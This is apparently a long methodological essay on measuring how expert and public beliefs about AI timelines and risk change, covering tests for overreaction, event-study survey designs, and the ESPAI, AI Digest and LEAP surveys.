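They may also have been rational and unlucky, with alarming news followed by reassuring news, twice. The equality holds only on average, so one sequence is weak evidence. A rational person who starts at 5% can't have an average movement above 0.0475, so a movement of 0.95 or more should happen at most one time in twenty. Reaching 0.95 would take 95 swings of ten points. Augenblick and Rabin describe such limits as very conservative, so the true threshold is probably lower. No single sequence of tiny changes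 can be ruled out, because a rational person's belief may change slowly for years while nothing happens.

Pooling many people's answers gives a usable test. As a rule of thumb from simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that would take 75 people whose answers swing as much as those of the person above. If each change were two points instead of ten, it would take 1,875 people over the same five waves. Small samples mislead because some news is rare. Someone who sees a slight chance of disaster each year will lower their estimate a little after each year without one, and a short panel may cover only such years.

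Testing even thousands of people on one question isn't enough, because they all see the same news. Suppose a new AI system rightly persuades everyone to go from 5% to 15%. Each person's movement is 0.01, but their uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so the whole panel appears to have moved too much. Over many unrelated questions, surprises like this balance out. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. By contrast, prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

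Too much movement can come from overreaction or from unreliable answers, and the test can't distinguish between them. A person who always believes 10%, but whose answers vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, adds about 0.005 of movement between consecutive waves without any fall in uncertainty. More waves make the excess easier to detect, because the noise keeps adding movement. A quick retest would show how much of the excess to attribute to noise. Augenblick and Rabin argue that errors large enough to distort the result are themselves a departure from rational belief, but finding out whether experts are overreacting to news about AI requires separating overreaction from noise.

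The test also misses some failures. Someone who writes 10% in every wave out of habit passes, because their answers show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The test can't detect a mistaken change that starts from exactly 50%. It also doesn't work on dates alone, because a date doesn't show how uncertain the person is. Someone whose expected HLMI date jumps between 2040 and 2090 might be behaving rationally if they consider a huge range of dates possible.

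For timelines, the organizers would need to ask for the probability of HLMI by a fixed calendar year, such as 2050. ESPAI's "within 20 years" refers to a different year in each wave, so answers from different waves concern different events. People must also eventually be able to judge whether the event happened, which is difficult for AI milestones with vague boundaries. LEAP has tried to avoid this problem by asking whether most of its own panelists will one day agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

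## Can a shift in belief be tied to a particular event?

When predicted HLMI dates really have moved, the easiest explanation is whatever made the news since the last wave. Political scientists test such claims by comparing answers given before an event with answers given after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, trace the practice back to at least 1969, when *Public Opinion Quarterly* ran a series of such studies, including one on the assassination of Martin Luther King. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, count more than 30 examples since 2015 in three leading political science journals.

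The method uses people's earlier answers to estimate what they would have said later if the event had not happened. If that estimate is inaccurate, the results will be too.

### Four sources of bias

Bertoli and colleagues define an event's effect as the difference between what people truly think after it and what they would have thought at the same moment without it. They show that a simple before-and-after comparison can miss this effect for four reasons, which add up:

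bias = difference in who answers + other changes over time + anticipation + change in misreporting

To put this in symbols, start with the people who answer after the event. Let T be their average true belief at that point, and C what it would have been without the event. Let B be what the same people believed at the time of the first wave, and B₀ what they would have believed then if no event had been on its way. F is the average true belief of the people who actually answered the first wave, and e₁ and e₂ are the average reporting errors in the two waves. Then

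estimated effect = (T + e₂) − (F + e₁)

true effect = T − C

bias = (B − F) + (C − B₀) + (B₀ − B) + (e₂ − e₁)

Suppose an AI company announces that it will launch a powerful system on 1 June. Researchers surveyed in May put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average, and those surveyed in late June put it at 14%. The June respondents are a more worried group who would have averaged 10% in May, so two of the six points come from the difference between the groups. Rumours of the launch had already raised the May estimates by one point, which hides one point of its effect. Unrelated news between the surveys added 1.5 points, and respondents in June exaggerate by half a point because worry has become fashionable. The total bias is 2 − 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 points, so the launch accounts for half of the apparent rise.

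Unrelated news and anticipation of the launch cause real changes in belief, as the launch itself does. Someone who only wants to know whether beliefs have changed doesn't need to separate these causes, but attributing the whole change to the launch gives a biased estimate of its effect.

The size of the anticipation term depends on what "without the event" means. If it means that the company postponed the launch at the last minute, the rumours would have circulated anyway, and the term is zero. If it means that nobody ever planned a launch, the rumours count as part of the event, and the May answers already contain some of its effect. Bertoli and colleagues ask researchers to say which alternative they mean. Researchers who choose the second can finish the first wave a week or more before the event, though this leaves more time for other news to affect the answers.

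### Surprises during fieldwork

Muñoz and colleagues proposed using events that happen while a survey is under way. Interviewing can take more than eight weeks in some of the countries that the Pew Research Center polls, according to its post *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?*, so some events are bound to happen during that time. Researchers then compare people interviewed before the event with those interviewed after it. This works if the interview date affects answers only through the event, and if the two groups would have answered similarly without it.

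The second condition often fails. The European Social Survey interviewed people in France from October 2014 to March 2015, and terrorists attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a 0–10 scale. But they were younger, better educated and more likely to have a job, because people who are often at home tend to answer first. In 18 of the survey's 21 countries, the more attempts interviewers needed to reach someone, the later the interview took place. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only the interviews within 20 days of the attack, which cut the French sample from 1,867 people to about 300, and weighted the groups interviewed before and after the attack to match. The estimated effect rose to 1.07 points.

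They also recommend looking for an "effect" on an earlier date when nothing happened, and on questions that the event shouldn't influence. Of the 44 published studies they reviewed, only six tried a false date. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million tests on false events, using surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods found a significant effect more than twice as often as the expected 5%. The main causes were changes in who was answering and existing trends in opinion.

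A single event is also a weak basis for a general claim. An earlier study had found that a 2013 shipwreck off Lampedusa, in which many migrants died, made Italians friendlier to immigration. Frese (2025), in *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths*, repeated the analysis for 15 later shipwrecks, using about 102,000 responses. Only one had a detectable effect, which was less than a quarter the size of the original. AI companies release new systems often, so anyone who tests enough releases will find one that seems to have changed opinion.

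Muñoz and colleagues restricted the method to unexpected events, since people may react to a foreseeable event in advance or put off the survey until it is over. They gave sports results as an example of an unexpected event and election results as an example of a foreseeable one, though they noted that some election results, such as Donald Trump's victory in 2016, come as a surprise. Bertoli and colleagues point out that in both cases people know the date but not the outcome. Because nearly every event is partly expected, they replace the two categories with an anticipation term that researchers have to consider each time. AI events also vary in how expected they are. Few people were waiting for ChatGPT, while GPT-4 had been rumoured for months.

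The second correction is a term for misreporting, because a frightening event can change how honestly or carefully people answer as well as what they think. The third correction concerns who counts as affected. Muñoz and colleagues treat people who never heard of the event as unaffected, but Bertoli and colleagues say nobody can draw that line sensibly, since it is unclear whether a minute of television coverage would count. They estimate the average effect on everyone who lived through the event, including people who ignored it. For ChatGPT, this would include researchers who had never tried it.

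### Finding comparable people

Most remedies deal with the difference in who answers. The simplest is quota sampling, in which organizers set the same targets in both waves, such as half from industry and half from universities, and turn people away once a group is full. This balances the traits they count, but Bertoli and colleagues show that it can make the overall bias worse. Suppose that, among the people the organizers keep, those in the second wave were already three points more worried than those in the first, while the reverse is true among the people they turn away. Counting everyone would cancel the two errors, but the quotas leave only the first. A similar problem arises if a group is harder to fill in the second wave and the organizers have to pay or pester people to take part. Bertoli and colleagues consider quotas a poor choice for measuring the effects of events.

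In a rolling cross-section, the organizers draw one large sample and randomly choose the day they contact each person. The National Annenberg Election Survey in the United States and the Canadian Election Study both work this way. Random dates make the people *invited* before and after an event alike, but not necessarily the people who reply. Some people would reply on any date, while others would reply only before or only after the event. If 20% of the people who reply after an alarming event would have ignored the same invitation beforehand, and they are ten points more worried than those who would reply at any time, they add two points to the apparent effect. Muñoz and colleagues found that even in the American and Canadian surveys, the interview date was related to some of the respondents' traits.

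Surveying the same people before and after an event removes differences between the two samples, but it introduces panel conditioning, in which taking one survey affects answers to the next. A longer gap between waves weakens conditioning but lets in more unrelated news, so the organizers can't easily reduce both biases at once. Changes in one person's answers also don't show how the event affected that person, because they also reflect other news and reporting errors.

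*The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining panel surveys with comparisons of people who answered before and after an unexpected event. If the event happens during one wave of a panel, researchers can use the earlier waves to check whether the two groups already differed. An expert panel with frequent waves would offer many chances to do this.

### Two questionnaires in random order

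Bertoli and colleagues also propose a new design, the dual randomized survey, in which people answer one survey before an event and another after it, but never see the same question twice. It requires an event with a known date, such as an international summit on AI. The survey team first lists people who seem likely to answer two surveys and writes two questionnaires. Survey A asks about AI risk, and Survey B covers something unrelated, such as how researchers feel about peer review.

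Before the summit, the organizers send everyone on the list either questionnaire A or questionnaire B at random, and drop those who don't reply. After the summit, they send everyone left the other questionnaire and drop anyone who doesn't complete it. Half of the remaining people will have answered A before the summit and half after it. Since chance decided each person's group, the difference between the two groups' average answers to A estimates the effect of the summit.

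The design depends on two assumptions besides the usual ones about other news, anticipation and misreporting. First, the order of the questionnaires must not affect who finishes both, which it could if A is much longer or more upsetting than B. Second, answering B must not change people's answers to A, at least on average. The organizers can partly check the first assumption. If 1,000 people finish both questionnaires, the number who took A first should be between about 469 and 531 in 95% of such surveys. The organizers can also compare the ages, jobs and other traits of people who took A first and people who took B first. The data can't test the second assumption as directly, so the choice of B matters a lot. A questionnaire on computing budgets, for instance, might change people's answers to A by reminding them how fast AI is growing.

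The design is less statistically precise because it compares different people. In simulations by Bertoli and colleagues, answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, the event raised them by five points on average, and a fifth of panel members repeated their old answers when they would otherwise have changed them. An ordinary panel was more reliable with 1,000 people, but the new design became more reliable at about 3,500.

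A rough calculation gives nearly the same number, about 3,400 people. The repeaters make the ordinary panel miss the true effect by a fifth of five points, or one point, however many people take part. The new design has no such bias, but with n people its standard error is 29 × √(4 / n), where 29 is the standard deviation of the answers, which comes to one point at that size. With fewer than 10% repeaters, the ordinary panel did better even with 10,000 people, and with more than 30%, the new design did better with as few as 2,000.

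A design that needs an event with a fixed date, and several thousand people to complete two questionnaires, looks hard to use with AI researchers. The largest ESPAI wave had 2,778 respondents, and they answered only once. The design is better suited to polls of the public.

### ChatGPT and everything after it

None of these designs was in place when forecast dates for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves. In those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed another that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments in the United States, Britain and the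 European Union were discussing or drafting AI rules. Grace and colleagues list these developments as background to their survey but don't attribute the shift to any of them.

The published dates are not enough to tie a shift in belief to a particular event. Two waves give one difference, which has at least half a dozen candidate causes. All of them reached researchers everywhere, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The letters and many of the new rules were also partly reactions to the chatbots, which makes them what Muñoz and colleagues call collateral events. They suggest treating an event and the reactions to it as a package. If the package is ChatGPT and the reactions to it, it may be fair to credit ChatGPT with most of what followed, assuming that no other company would soon have released something similar.

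Only the American executive order on AI can be ruled out as a direct influence. It came out on 30 October 2023, six days after the survey closed, so it could only have affected the answers of people who expected it.

If the letters had persuaded many researchers that AI was dangerous, their survey estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome should have risen, but they didn't. Opposing influences may have hidden an effect, but there is no sign of a large one. In 2023, most respondents said that progress in their area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The median respondent had spent five years in the area, so that second half began around the spring of 2021, well before ChatGPT. This would fit a gradual change of mind that started earlier, but the HLMI date in the 2022 survey had barely moved since 2016. A sudden change after August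 2022 fits the dates better, but because there was no wave in the winter of 2022–23, the drop could have come in any month between the two surveys.

A rolling cross-section would have shown the month when forecasts shifted. If AI Impacts had spread its 2023 invitations evenly over the fourteen months between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, with the same response rate and the same share of respondents asked the HLMI question, about 120 people a month would have answered it. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 years, each monthly average would have had a standard error of about 2.7 years. That is precise enough to show whether a sudden thirteen-year drop came before or after ChatGPT's release. Monthly averages could not have separated the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter calling for a pause, because both came out in the same month.

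AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those surveyed in the summer of 2022, and one or more things that happened in between probably changed many people's minds. ChatGPT is a plausible guess for the main cause, but the thirteen-year drop in timelines would include the effect of anything else that changed researchers' minds during that period.

A Swiss study of the public has the same limitation. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 others in July and August 2023, with quotas for age, gender and language region. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven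 situations described. Baumann and colleagues connect the fall to the boom in generative AI, during which the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled. They mostly write that the two are "associated". The design can't support a stronger claim, because it compares only two surveys, and other news in the seventeen months between them could also explain the change.

### A new model in the middle of a survey

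A forecasting survey by the website AI Digest came closer to catching a change as it happened. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the predictions of 421 people about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. About three weeks in, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which it said had solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

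Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts were generally higher after the announcement, with the largest gap for FrontierMath. The median FrontierMath forecast rose from roughly 10% before the announcement to roughly 50% after it, based on figures from Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark. The eventual result was 40.7%.

All four biases could have contributed. AI Digest recruited people through Twitter, its newsletter and its own contacts, and some well-known researchers shared their forecasts, so the later respondents may have followed different people from the earlier ones. This could have shifted the results, because people who expected HLMI before 2030 also gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath. Other models were improving in the same weeks. The organizers also updated the questionnaire while the survey was running. It showed the best scores to date, which Epoch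 AI reports changed several weeks after the launch. Someone who answered in January may have read about o3's score in the question itself, even if they had missed the news. The update would then have changed the wording and delivered the news at once, and only a test on random halves of the sample could have separated the two effects.

Even so, o3 almost certainly caused most of the jump. The question was about the best score by the end of 2025, and no forecaster who accepts that a model has already reached 24% can sensibly predict 10%, the typical earlier answer. Few events bear so directly on a survey question. By contrast, no new model makes an HLMI date of 2047 impossible, and nothing announced so far rules out a 5% chance of extinction.

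The survey also asked for HLMI dates and the probability of an extremely bad outcome, but Binksmith and colleagues published before-and-after comparisons only for the forecasts about 2025, so we don't know whether the same news changed the long-run answers. The respondents were also an unusual group. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

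Epoch AI could also check whether people had moved too far, because the forecasts were for a date that has now passed. The median forecast was too low before the announcement and too high after it, with the second error about a third the size of the first. Part of the reason may be that the announcement overstated o3's performance. OpenAI's figure came from its own tests, while Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%. Forecasters could therefore have reacted sensibly to the announcement and still been wrong.

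### Before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin and Soares polled the audience at the start and end of the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

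The main question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. They describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

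| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their answer | Lowered their answer | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study's main strength is that the same people answered both polls only about an hour apart, so other news can't explain the change. The smaller shift among people who already knew the arguments is also believable, since they had less to learn. It fits earlier projects in which experts and superforecasters argued about AI risk for weeks and hardly changed their views. But the fall among the ten self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

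An hour is also a very short gap between polls, so some people may have stuck to their first answer, which would hide some of the effect. On the other hand, the audience had just listened to a speaker who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone, and some may have picked a higher range out of politeness or because it was the obvious response. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this risk and point out that the poll was anonymous. It also matters that the speaker is a co-author of the study.

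The 40 people who answered only the first poll are a smaller problem than they might seem, because their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel out the rise among the 89. That could have happened if many of them left early because they found the talk unconvincing.

The audience differed much more from the public. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. The talk might have moved a random group more, because they would have known less, or it might have moved them less, because they would have been harder to interest.

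The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the question. Kestin and Soares could have polled the audience of an unrelated lecture twice in the same way, or asked half the audience about AI at the start and the other half at the end. The second option, a small version of the dual randomized survey, would have avoided asking anyone the question twice. But with about 45 people in each half and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference would have been about five points, nearly as large as the change they found.

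## How well does the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel measure changes in belief?

LEAP has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, completing ten waves by July 2026, so it should be far better than ESPAI at showing who changed their mind and when. But almost every wave has new questions, and the organizers appear to have published only one comparison of members' old and new answers. That comparison shows a small rise in how much members expect AI to matter by 2040. The first questions about a global catastrophe caused by AI seem to date from the ninth wave, so LEAP can't yet show whether its members have become more worried about one.

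### Who joined

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people at AI companies, and research staff at policy institutes, then widened the lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 to get enough members. Of the 4,013, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three waves. The rate was 11% for policy staff, 8.5% for computer scientists and economists, and 3.5% for people in industry. Another 59 experts, presumably recruited through recommendations from invitees or from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, brought the total to 339.

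ESPAI's response rate is about twice as high, but it involves only one survey, while LEAP involves about twelve a year for at least three years. Few busy people will agree to that, and those who do are probably unusually interested in the future of AI.

The organizers also invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 took part, and about 2,600 members of the American public, of whom about 1,400 took part. Most of the public sample had already worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier projects, some of which lasted for weeks, and the organizers chose them because they had been especially engaged. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school. Weighting makes this sample resemble the population in traits such as age, income and party, but it can't remove the effects of earlier forecasting experience. If answering forecasting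 questions changes how people think about AI, some of that change had happened before Wave 1.

The experts who answered Wave 1 differed from the people on the original invitation lists.

| | Invitation lists | Wave 1 experts | Wave 1 experts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
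| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and concern about AI risk is common in it. Murphy and colleagues used a broad definition that includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. They corrected the imbalance by raking, which adjusts people's weights until the sample matches its targets on each trait, and their main results did not change.

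That is reassuring about Effective Altruism but less so about the AI labs, because at most 27 people (8% of at most 339) come from them, and each counts about double. The weights also can't correct for a difference in outlook between the 3.5% of industry invitees who joined and those who didn't, unless that difference is correlated with a trait on the organizers' list.

### Paid to be accurate

Each survey has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public get $8 a survey. The organizers also give prizes for the best written explanations and for accuracy, which they score with rules that reward people most, on average, for reporting what they really believe. They keep the criteria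 for judging explanations secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them.

All this should reduce careless answers. But members can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's and, once the outcomes are known, see how accurate they were. Murphy and colleagues expect people to adjust their later forecasts in response. This panel conditioning is deliberate. It probably improves members' forecasts, but it also makes them less like the thousands of experts who declined the invitation.

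The background information in the questionnaire can also change answers. One question asked members to forecast the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. The questionnaire gave the current figure as 2%, a working paper's estimate that was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. If the question were repeated, it would have to show the new estimate, which has a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who had assumed ninefold growth might then answer 37%, even if no AI system had improved in the meantime.

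### How many have stayed?

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. The first figure doesn't fit their own counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, so a 23% fall would mean that about 360 completed Wave 1, but only 339 experts completed any of the first three waves. Based on these counts, the fall was at most 18%.

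| | Completed at least one of Waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 277 | 263 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 | 983 |
| Total | about 1,799 | 1,357 | 1,302 |

The percentages make sense if they describe the whole panel. A 23% fall to 1,357 implies about 1,760 people in Wave 1, slightly fewer than the 1,799 who ever took part. The losses the paper reports for each group after Wave 2, which produce the last column of the table, also work out to 4% for everyone and 5% for experts. On this reading, the public sample lost about a quarter of its members after the first survey, and the experts lost considerably less.

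For later waves there is one useful number. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, about nine months apart. At most 399 can have completed Wave 1, so at least 66% were still answering. Even if every superforecaster stayed, at least 60% of the experts did. That is a good result for a panel that asks so much of its members, and the pay presumably helped. (Some of the missing people may have skipped only Wave 8 and come back since.)

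### One question, asked twice

The repeated question was how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Matched experts raised their forecasts by 0.20 points and matched superforecasters by 0.39. The public's forecast rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The probabilities behind these averages show that experts' beliefs changed only slightly. In Wave 1, the average expert gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium" (Level 9, the level of agriculture). In Wave 8, the average expert gave 35%, split between 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Superforecasters changed more visibly, as the level they most often rated most likely went from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" in Wave 8.

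Attrition is unlikely to have produced the rise. Comparing people with themselves removes the direct effect of members leaving, but those who left may have changed their minds in the other direction. If 60% of the experts stayed and their average answer rose by 0.20 points, the average among the other 40% would have had to fall by 0.30 points to cancel the rise across the original group, and by more if more than 60% stayed. That could happen if most of those who left had grown bored with AI, but it is hard to believe given how AI developed over those months. Random noise is even less likely to explain the rise, which is several times the likely error in an average of 264 people.

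Panel conditioning is harder to dismiss. Members could answer six other surveys between the two waves, and they had seen one another's forecasts. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17, as one would expect if superforecasters had looked at the experts' answers and moved toward them. But superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts of AI risk during the 2022 tournament, when they had months of experts' arguments to read, so they are more likely to have reacted to what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

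The public's very small change is slight evidence against conditioning, because those members took the same series of surveys as the experts. But they spent less time on each one, and many were already experienced survey-takers when they joined. A much better test would have been to add a few dozen new experts in Wave 8 and compare their first answers with those of the existing experts.

On 8 May, during fieldwork, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result for Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from the previous best of 1.5 hours.

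Only people who answered in the last four of the 22 days could have seen this result. If members responded at an even pace, 18% of them answered in those four days, and their forecasts would have had to be 1.1 points higher than everyone else's to produce the experts' whole rise. Deadlines attract late replies, but even if half the experts had answered in those days, the result would have had to add 0.4 points to each of their forecasts. The result may have contributed a little. Other news about Mythos had been out for longer and could have affected more people.

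The rise is therefore probably a real change of mind, mostly in response to AI progress. LEAP's data only show that it happened during the nine months between the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys, because the monthly surveys in between asked about other things.

This change of mind is also about how much AI will matter, which is separate from how dangerous it will be or when it will reach a given ability. Level 9 could be very good or very bad. In Wave 8, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the results under a headline about panelists updating their "timelines", but the wave's questions on when AI will reach a given ability seem to have been new, so the answers are a baseline and can't yet show whether the expected dates are moving.

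### A first measurement of catastrophic risk

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for such a catastrophe caused by AI on the assumption of slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives them without any assumption. The median expert's answers were:

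| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's 5% for 2100 and ESPAI's 5% median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome come from very different questions, so the match doesn't show that expert opinion on AI risk has stayed the same for a decade. LEAP's question would count a war that killed a tenth of humanity because of an AI error, but not a future in which AI permanently took control of a healthy, well-fed population.

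When LEAP repeats its questions, asking about slow and rapid progress separately could help show why people's estimates of the risk have changed. A person's overall estimate is the average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose someone gives slow progress a 25% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 25%, and puts the risk in those cases at 2%, 4% and 10%. The overall risk is 0.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 5%. If they later think the scenarios are 15%, 45% and 40% likely, but don't change their estimate of the risk in each, the overall risk rises to 0.3 + 1.8 + 4 = 6.1%. Their estimate has risen because they expect faster progress, not because they think rapid progress is more dangerous than before. A single question on overall risk can't distinguish between these reasons.

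Wave 9 also included a question about a lesser disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. The public gave the lowest probability although it is the most pessimistic group about AI's effect on the country. Anyone who uses LEAP to track "concern" will have to choose which of these two measures to follow.

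The next wave, in June and July 2026, moved on to possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives and economic growth. It appears to be the most recent wave with published results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no questions from this wave that were repeated from earlier ones.

The Institute now has a risk series that it updates often, but the forecasts come from AI models rather than people. Since September 2026, its Automated AI Risk Outlook dashboard has published the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, the median chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the LEAP experts' forecasts at every date.

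A change in these numbers could easily be a composition effect, since the four places go to the models that score highest on a general test of ability, and new models will keep replacing old ones. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model that also forecast 7.5% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to between 6.75% and 7.5%, even if the other three forecasts stayed the same.

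### When the members decide the answer

The organizers can't score a forecast without knowing what happened, and some things they want to ask about have no official record. For these, they ask members to predict what the panel itself will say. In one Wave 1 question, they described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's members would then choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

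The launch report described the results as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote may well give them a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, volcanologists in 2050 will nearly all agree on whether a certain volcano has erupted, so a sensible prediction of the share who will say it has is close to 0% or 100%, however uncertain you are about the volcano.

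The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Adapting the example slightly, take a member who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their average expectation for the share of votes is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

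LEAP scores forecasts by squared error, which rewards reporting the average, so this person should answer 36%. If it used absolute error, which rewards reporting the median, their best answer would be 20%. Most readers wanted to know the 23% figure, but a person should give that answer only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Few members probably did this arithmetic, especially since the question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted he had answered the wrong question. The organizers had dropped a different question, about AI in schools, because so many people had misread it.

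LEAP's side reasonably argued that nobody will be able to say officially in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", and that without an agreed outcome there can be no prizes for accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the format separates a person's own stubborn opinion from their view of what their peers will conclude. titotal replied that a single number can't separate the two. A member who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panel will answer at random whatever happens. The suggested fix was to ask for the probability directly and then add a question about the panel, which the organizers could score.

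Karger considered the effect on the report small because several pieces of evidence supported each of its main findings. That is fair to the report as a whole, but only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and this was one of them. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of members to choose the rapid scenario.

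The correction may make the question harder to track. Members who misread it in 2025 may have followed the argument and might read it correctly next time. The person in the example would then go from 23% to 36% only because they understood the question differently.

When a vote of the panel decides a question, attrition can change the outcome as well as the forecasts. Suppose 300 members are to vote on whether some milestone has arrived, with a majority needed, and 160 of them believe that it has. If 60 of those 160 and 20 of the other 140 stop answering before the vote, only 100 of the remaining 220 members, or 45%, vote yes. The milestone officially hasn't arrived, although 53% of the original members think it has. A member who forecast the state of AI perfectly would lose the prize to someone who had guessed which members would quit. Weighting the votes would help only if the two sides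 differed in traits such as employer or age.

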